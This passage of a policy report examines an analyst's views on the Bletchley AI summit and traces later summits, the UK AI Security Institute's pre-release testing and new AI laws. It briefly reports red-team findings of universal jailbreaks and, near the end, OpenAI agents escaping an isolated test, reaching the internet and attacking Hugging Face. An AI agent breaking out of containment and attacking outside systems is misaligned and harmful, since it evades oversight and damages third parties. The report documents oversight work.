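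Trager was more positive after the second day. In the University of Oxford's *Oxford AI experts comment on the outcomes*, he praised the safety institutes, Bengio's scientific report and the invitation to China. He also welcomed the recognition that somebody must monitor AI's development as well as its deployment, which addressed part of Rogoyski's concern. But he still saw no agreed path to international standards and oversight.

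Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh of the University of Cambridge put more weight on the agreement itself. He found it "tremendously heartening" that countries from Kenya to the United States and China shared these priorities, and thought this showed more room for agreement than people often assume. The test would be whether they cooperated on concrete steps, and he hoped the South Korean summit would settle which standards had to be international and which countries could set for themselves. He also warned that evaluations were immature, and that it was exceptionally hard to guarantee the safety of systems that can act in many ways in open-ended settings. Rogoyski did not discuss this problem, but it limits what a binding rule could achieve, because a requirement from Parliament that developers prove a model is safe means little if nobody knows how to prove it.

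Other experts disagreed about whether the Declaration dealt with the right risks. Elena Simperl of King's College London worried that it still emphasised frontier models when powerful AI systems of the past ten years were already doing real harm. Aldo Faisal of Imperial College London welcomed a shift away from existential risks "inspired" by science fiction and towards practical regulation. Both could find support in the text, because the signatories listed bias and privacy among their concerns but built their agenda around frontier AI. But Faisal was too generous about regulation, since the governments had not agreed on any. Rogoyski took neither side, and was more concerned with whether anyone would have to act on the risks than with which ones the governments had named.

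Rogoyski wanted hard regulation because AI was changing so fast. Brent Mittelstadt of the Oxford Internet Institute wanted it for almost the opposite reason. He told the University of Oxford that researchers had spent a decade studying the harms of existing AI and developing remedies, so governments had no excuse to wait. Mittelstadt's argument is easier to defend because it does not depend on a forecast, but rules for today's systems might do little about the more powerful ones that worried Rogoyski.

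Felipe Thomaz of Oxford's Saïd Business School feared that regulation would protect the largest companies, which already had the data and the contacts in government, from smaller competitors. He wrote as if governments already required their approval before release, but they had not agreed to that at Bletchley. Still, his worry applies to the binding arrangements Rogoyski wanted. Costly rules could concentrate power in the hands of the few, which Rogoyski hoped to avoid.

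### Martin's defence, and whether a binding text was possible

Ciaran Martin, a former head of the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, attended the first day and defended the summit against the charge that it was weak. In the Blavatnik School of Government's *Optimists, doomers and securo-pragmatists*, he conceded that the Declaration contained little detail, but argued that the alternative was no summit at all rather than a better one. Holding none, he said, would have meant repeating what happened with the internet, which engineers built without security in mind and which still exposes people to cyberattacks every day.

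Martin thought the word "summit" had raised false hopes, because Europeans associate it with exhausted leaders arguing over a text until 4am and then agreeing something legally binding. "Bletchley was never going to do that," he wrote. He saw it as more of a conference, which had given officials a framework, colleagues in other countries and deadlines to work towards.

"Nothing" was an exaggeration, because the G7 countries had just agreed a voluntary code for AI developers, Biden had signed his order, and the EU was finishing its law. Keegan McBride of Oxford even thought the American order and the G7's work had undercut the summit. But none of these brought China into the discussion, so Martin was right that Bletchley added something.

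Martin's defence does not really answer Rogoyski, who had welcomed the Declaration and could accept that it was better than nothing. They disagreed about timing. Martin expected AI governance to take years, if not decades, to evolve, and on that view a first conversation with two more meetings planned was a good start. Rogoyski thought much more powerful models might be only months away.

Martin was almost certainly right that these governments would not have signed a binding text in November 2023. Gina Raimondo, the US commerce secretary, praised in her speech the voluntary commitments her government had secured from American companies. The United States and China were in a dispute over chips. Von der Leyen called for binding rules and public powers of intervention, but EU members were divided over how strictly to regulate the models underlying generative AI, according to Cooley's *Beyond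 the UK AI Safety Summit* (2023). The organisers also had only ten weeks to prepare.

Later events suggest the same. China did not join the governments' commitments at the Seoul summit in 2024, as the European Policy Centre's *The Paris Summit* notes. The United States and Britain rejected even the final declaration of the Paris summit in 2025, according to ECFR's *Regulate or stagnate*. Axios (2026) reported that the American government's review of advanced models before release was still voluntary in September 2026.

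Rogoyski described international agreement only as the ideal and did not claim that a treaty had been within reach. Each government could also pass its own laws, so his criticism is fairer when applied to the governments than to the Declaration, and fairest when applied to the British government. Sunak acknowledged at the summit that binding requirements would "likely be necessary". Within a week, the King's Speech, which sets out the government's planned laws, included no AI bill.

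## Seoul, Paris and the institute's record, 2024 to 2026

### Rogoyski's later remarks

On 6 February 2024 the government responded to the consultation on its AI White Paper. In response, Rogoyski told the Science Media Centre that there was "a timeline problem". He expected ministers to put no legal duties on AI companies before the general election, and he thought the next government, whatever its party, would need months to decide what to do. He expected all this to take a couple of years. By then, he said, AI would have moved on, and the UK would "probably have no choice" but to follow the American and European approach.

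He also wanted Britain to spend substantially more on AI "just to stay in the game". He said that any one of the large American AI companies spent more on research and development than British government and industry combined. He probably meant AI research, since the claim is implausible for research in general.

On 17 April 2024 the Labour MP Nia Griffith repeated the forecast in the Commons and asked Michelle Donelan, the Technology Secretary, for a timetable, as Parallel Parliament's *Oral Answers to Questions Debate* (2024) records. Donelan replied that Griffith was confusing regulation with legislation. She said Britain already had plenty of regulation and would eventually legislate, but the government wanted to get the law right, and she gave no date. The University of Surrey later listed the exchange as significant evidence of its influence on policy, which overstates that influence,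 because the policy stayed the same.

Rogoyski seems to have made no public comment on the Seoul summit, the Paris summit or the institute's change of name, but he kept working on AI policy. According to the University of Surrey, he and three colleagues published a report in March 2024 on AI and the coming election, and in August he co-wrote a response to the government on the cyber security of AI.

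In January 2025 he wrote about the new Labour government's AI Opportunities Action Plan, which made 50 recommendations for growth and better public services. The headline of his article, *The UK government wants to unleash AI's huge potential* (Rogoyski, 2025), described the plan as welcome but said the risks needed careful consideration. In a reprint, *The UK Government's AI Strategy Balances Potential with Risk Consideration*, he welcomed Prime Minister Keir Starmer's talking about AI in "such glowing terms" and noted that ministers had adopted all the investor Matt Clifford's recommendations.

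That year he also contributed to a report from the Alan Turing Institute, Britain's national centre for AI and data science, about fears that foreign states were targeting British AI research. At a Turing Institute event, he credited Britain's standing as an "AI superpower" to its talent, ideas and universities, and said the country had to think hard about protecting that knowledge. In 2023 he had compared the United States and China to steamrollers and suggested that Britain had little say in what they did. The two views are compatible, because a country can be good at research without controlling the companies that use it.

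### The summits in Seoul, Paris and India

Britain and South Korea hosted the second summit on 21 and 22 May 2024, mostly online. The agenda had grown from safety to include innovation and inclusivity, according to the law firm Freshfields' *Seoul Summit sees further developments in international governance of frontier AI*. Sixteen companies from the United States, China, the Middle East and Europe signed voluntary Frontier AI Safety Commitments. Those that had not yet published a framework for measuring their models' risks promised to do so before the next summit, according to the UK government's *New commitment to deepen work on severe AI risks*. The government's *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* reports that more organisations had joined by February 2025.

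The Chinese signature was an advance on Bletchley, where no Chinese developer had joined the plan for testing. But the Chinese government did not join the ministers' statement on severe risks. Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh of the University of Cambridge had hoped the Seoul summit would settle which safety standards had to be international. Ministers instead agreed to develop proposals for discussion in France.

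National leaders also agreed to set up a network of AI safety institutes. The Asia Pacific Foundation of Canada's *South Korea’s Tech Prowess Takes Centre Stage at AI Seoul Summit* noted that South Korea had failed to pass its own AI law before the meeting, and took this as a reminder of how hard it is to turn pledges into action.

The Paris summit of February 2025 went badly for anyone who hoped governments would build on Bletchley. The BBC's *UK and US refuse to sign international AI declaration* reports that JD Vance, the American vice-president, told the other leaders to put "pro-growth AI policies" ahead of safety, while President Macron defended the need for rules. The United States and Britain declined to sign the final declaration. China signed it, according to Hallam (2025) in *US, UK decline to sign Paris AI summit declaration*, as did 57 other countries, the EU and the African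 Union.

A British government spokesperson said ministers agreed with much of the declaration, but that it lacked "practical clarity on global governance" and did not sufficiently address harder questions of national security, according to Silicon UK's *US, UK Refuse To Sign AI Declaration*. Britain did sign separate agreements in Paris on sustainability and cybersecurity. The minister for AI said only that the government "didn't quite agree with" parts of the declaration. Figueiredo and Hersey (2025), in *UK just ‘didn't agree' with parts of AI summit declaration, minister says*, mentioned speculation that Britain wanted to side with the United States.

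The complaint about practical clarity is hard to take at face value, because Britain had organised the Bletchley summit, whose declaration set out no practical system of global governance either. The point about national security is more convincing, since the Bletchley summit had dealt at length with cyberattacks and biological weapons. *What Comes After the Paris AI Summit?*, published by the British defence think tank RUSI, similarly complained that Paris had abandoned the caution of the earlier summits for "boosterism".

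India hosted the next summit in February 2026. Beforehand, several academics at King's College London asked governments to look past the hype and consider whether AI was useful, sustainable and trustworthy in people's lives, according to the university's *King's academics share priorities for global AI summit in India*. Elena Simperl, who had criticised the Bletchley Declaration's emphasis on frontier models, said 2026 had to be the year AI proved its worth.

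### From safety to security

Peter Kyle, Donelan's Labour successor, announced the institute's new name at the Munich Security Conference on 14 February 2025, three days after Britain declined to sign in Paris. In a letter to the chair of the Commons science committee, Kyle (2025) wrote that "AI Security Institute" better described the institute's focus on serious risks with security implications. His examples were chemical and biological weapons, cyberattacks, fraud and child sexual abuse.

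Sunak had promised that the institute would examine every kind of risk, from "social harms like bias and misinformation" to the most extreme. The Independent's *Experts ‘deeply concerned’ as Government agency drops focus on bias in AI* quoted Andrew Dudfield of the fact-checking charity Full Fact, who called the change a "disappointing downgrade of ethical considerations". Michael Rovatsos of the University of Edinburgh had predicted in October 2023 that the institute would concentrate on specific national security threats, and he was largely right. Rogoyski had hoped the institute would find practical ways to make general principles for AI stick, but it is unlikely to do much of that with little interest in bias.

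Kyle's list matches the criminals, terrorists and hostile states that Rogoyski had worried about. In a written statement to the UK Parliament on 24 February 2025, the government cited Yoshua Bengio's scientific report and accepted that risks might also come from AI itself, acting without human checks.

### Access to American and Chinese models

Rogoyski proposed judging the institute by its access to new models, its speed and its influence on deployment. He does not seem to have published a verdict, so this report's comparison with the institute's later record is not his.

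Outsiders had little by which to judge the institute in its first six months. In the Commons debate of April 2024, Greg Clark, the Conservative chair of the science committee, asked whether the institute had seen the new models that developers were about to release, and whether developers had changed any model at its request. According to Parallel Parliament, Donelan replied that the institute was testing models before and after release, but she would not name them because the information was commercially sensitive. On whether developers had changed any model, she said only that the government expected "relevant action" where the institute found risks.

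On 22 May, during the Seoul summit, Matt Rodda of Labour claimed that developers had refused to share information with the institute and left it "toothless". The minister rejected this description, according to Parallel Parliament's *Matt Rodda* (2024). Computer Weekly's *UK AI Safety Institute to open San Francisco branch* reports that the institute declined that month to say which companies' models it had tested. Rodda may have exaggerated, but nobody outside government and the companies could tell by how much.

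Late in 2024, the British institute and its American counterpart published joint reports on their pre-release tests of two models, an upgraded version of Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet and then OpenAI's o1. Two leading American developers had therefore done what they had agreed to do at Bletchley. The AI Security Institute now lists testing leading systems before their public release first among its activities. In a 2026 assessment, *Britain sets AI safety standards*, the Washington think tank CEPA judged the institute to be ahead of its counterparts in other countries.

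Access still depends on goodwill, and a company could choose to cooperate on one model and not on another.

The evidence on China is much thinner. In its February 2025 statement, the government told the UK Parliament that American companies had led the way in taking security risks seriously, and promised that the institute would test models "wherever they come from, open or closed". The institute can do this fairly easily for open Chinese models, but it would need a Chinese company's cooperation to examine a closed model before release. According to CEPA, China has since set up its own institute, which could give British officials a body to work with or give Chinese developers a reason to deal only with Beijing. So far, there is clear evidence for only the American part of the access that Rogoyski asked for.

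### Speed

The institute's speed is hard to measure because it can start only when a developer hands over a model, but the two joint reports of 2024 give some idea. Anthropic released its upgraded model on 22 October, and the institutes published their findings four weeks later, on 19 November. OpenAI released o1 on 5 December, and the report on it followed within two weeks. The institutes had tested the models before release, so the companies could act on the findings, but everyone else read the results when the models were already on sale. The institutes also cautioned that their time and resources had been limited.

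Rogoyski's fear that AI would have moved on before the institutes understood how to operate was too pessimistic about their start. Within about a year of its launch, the British institute was testing major models in time for their release. It is harder to say whether the tests were thorough enough. According to Computer Weekly, the institute said its results were only a snapshot of what a model could do. Such results go out of date when developers improve a model after release or give it new tools.

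In May 2024 the institute released Inspect, its software for running evaluations, so that companies, universities and other governments could build their own tests. This was probably a better way to address the shortage of testers than recruitment alone, because the government paid much less than companies did.

### Influence on releases and safeguards

Clark's question, whether developers had changed their models at the institute's request, now has at least a partial answer. In September 2025 Anthropic said that British and American government testers had attacked the filters meant to stop its models from helping with dangerous requests. The testers found a universal jailbreak, a method of getting past the safeguards on almost any subject. Anthropic said it had restructured its safeguards as a result, instead of closing only that gap. OpenAI said the same month that the British institute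 had sent it more than a dozen detailed reports of weaknesses, some of which had led to fixes.

These are the companies' own accounts, and both companies gain from appearing cooperative. But the accounts are easier to believe because they admit specific faults in the companies' products. Neither company described a case in which the institute had stopped a release. The institute seems to have had influence through its skill in finding faults, while relying on the companies to fix them.

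In its *Frontier AI Trends Report* of December 2025, the institute wrote that its testers had found universal jailbreaks in every system they examined, but that the newer of two models released six months apart had taken about 40 times as much effort to jailbreak as the older one. Safeguards can evidently improve quickly when developers work on them, though the institute was at most partly responsible for the improvement. Rogoyski had said it would be technically difficult to build AI that filters out dangerous information. The figure indicates that this has become less difficult, at least for closed models, whose developers can keep the filters in place.

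The Ada Lovelace Institute questioned the reliance on voluntary testing in May 2024, Computer Weekly reports. Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, called outside testing "a really important part of the AI ecosystem", according to CEPA. Government institutes know things about national security that companies do not, which is a good reason to involve them in testing. CEPA warned that companies could face a confusing patchwork of tests if every government developed its own standards.

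A test before release also comes too late for some accidents. In July 2026 OpenAI agents got out of a supposedly isolated cybersecurity test, connected to the internet and attacked Hugging Face, a site where developers share AI models. The harm came from the company's own testing rather than from a product on sale, so even a perfect record on "global deployments", the subject of Rogoyski's third test, would not have covered it. Examining models early in training, as some participants at Bletchley wanted governments to do, would have been a better safeguard, although it might not have caught a fault in the test environment.

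### Binding rules since Bletchley

Rogoyski complained in November 2023 that governments had agreed on principles but nothing binding. He did not make the comparison with later laws, since he wrote before any of them took effect.

His forecast for Britain was, if anything, too hopeful. Labour won the July 2024 election, and that month Kyle promised to consult "shortly" on regulating frontier AI. The junior minister Clark (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence*, later repeated the party's promise of binding requirements for "the handful of companies developing the most powerful AI models". The same proposals would have made the institute permanent, according to the UK Parliament's *Artificial Intelligence*. By June 2025 an MP was citing reports that the consultation would not appear until summer 2026, according to Westminster Brief's *Topical Questions*.

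In November 2025 the UK still had no binding AI framework, as Centre Think Tank complained in *AI leadership requires legislation* (2025). The following month, according to Westminster Brief's *AI Safety*, an MP warned in a debate that "it might be too late" to regain control of AI if Parliament did not regulate at the right time. Two years earlier, Rogoyski had given much the same reason for acting quickly.

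By May 2026 ministers were describing a different approach. Asked how the government would ensure responsible development, Kanishka Narayan, another junior minister, named the institute, a larger industry of private firms that check AI systems, and "robust regulation at the point of use" (Westminster Brief, *Artificial Intelligence*). Such rules apply to the hospital or bank that uses a model and have little effect on what developers build.

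Ministers have a case for waiting, because a law written in 2024 might have needed rewriting by now, and strict rules might have driven investment elsewhere. Rogoyski's institute disputed the second point. In its response to a consultation on AI and copyright, the University of Surrey called uncertainty about regulation probably the biggest disincentive to training models in the UK, and asked for a clear approach as soon as possible.

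Since August 2025, the European Union's AI Act has required the makers of general-purpose models to keep technical documentation, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of their training data. Stricter duties apply to models that pose a "systemic risk", which the Act presumes of any model trained with more than 10²⁵ arithmetic operations. Their developers must evaluate the models, reduce serious risks, protect the models against theft and report serious incidents. The Act is binding in Rogoyski's sense and sets the kind of threshold that the Bletchley Declaration lacked. But the Commission first proposed it in 2021, so it was slow even compared with the pace he complained about.

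Rogoyski expected Britain to follow Europe and the United States, but those two were not heading the same way. President Trump overturned Biden's executive order in 2025, as AIhub's *Top AI ethics and policy issues of 2025* (2026) notes. A national government can evidently remove binding requirements as easily as it imposes them. In Britain, when the Conservatives asked the government to rule out alignment with the EU's AI Act, the minister promised only a "pragmatic, not dogmatic" approach, according to Westminster Brief's *Topical Questions*.

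European law may still affect Britain. Nicole Wheeler of the University of Birmingham suggested to the Science Media Centre in October 2023 that EU rules could become the standard for any developer that wanted a global market. British customers would then get some of the protection without a British law, but Parliament would have no say in the rules.

American states have partly filled the gap in federal regulation. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires large developers to publish safety frameworks and report serious incidents within 15 days, and it protects whistleblowers. New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027 and sets a 72-hour deadline for those reports for developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue, according to The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (2026). A first violation can cost up to $1 million, a small sum for companies of that size.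 Both laws make mandatory what companies had promised voluntarily at Seoul. Neither requires every model to pass an outside evaluation before release, as Wheeler proposed.

Progress between states has been slower. Britain helped to draft the Council of Europe's convention on AI, human rights, democracy and the rule of law, which Opinio Juris' *The UK’s Contribution to Developing the International Governance of AI Safety* (2025) calls the first treaty on AI. However, a treaty binds the states that ratify it and applies to developers only through national law.
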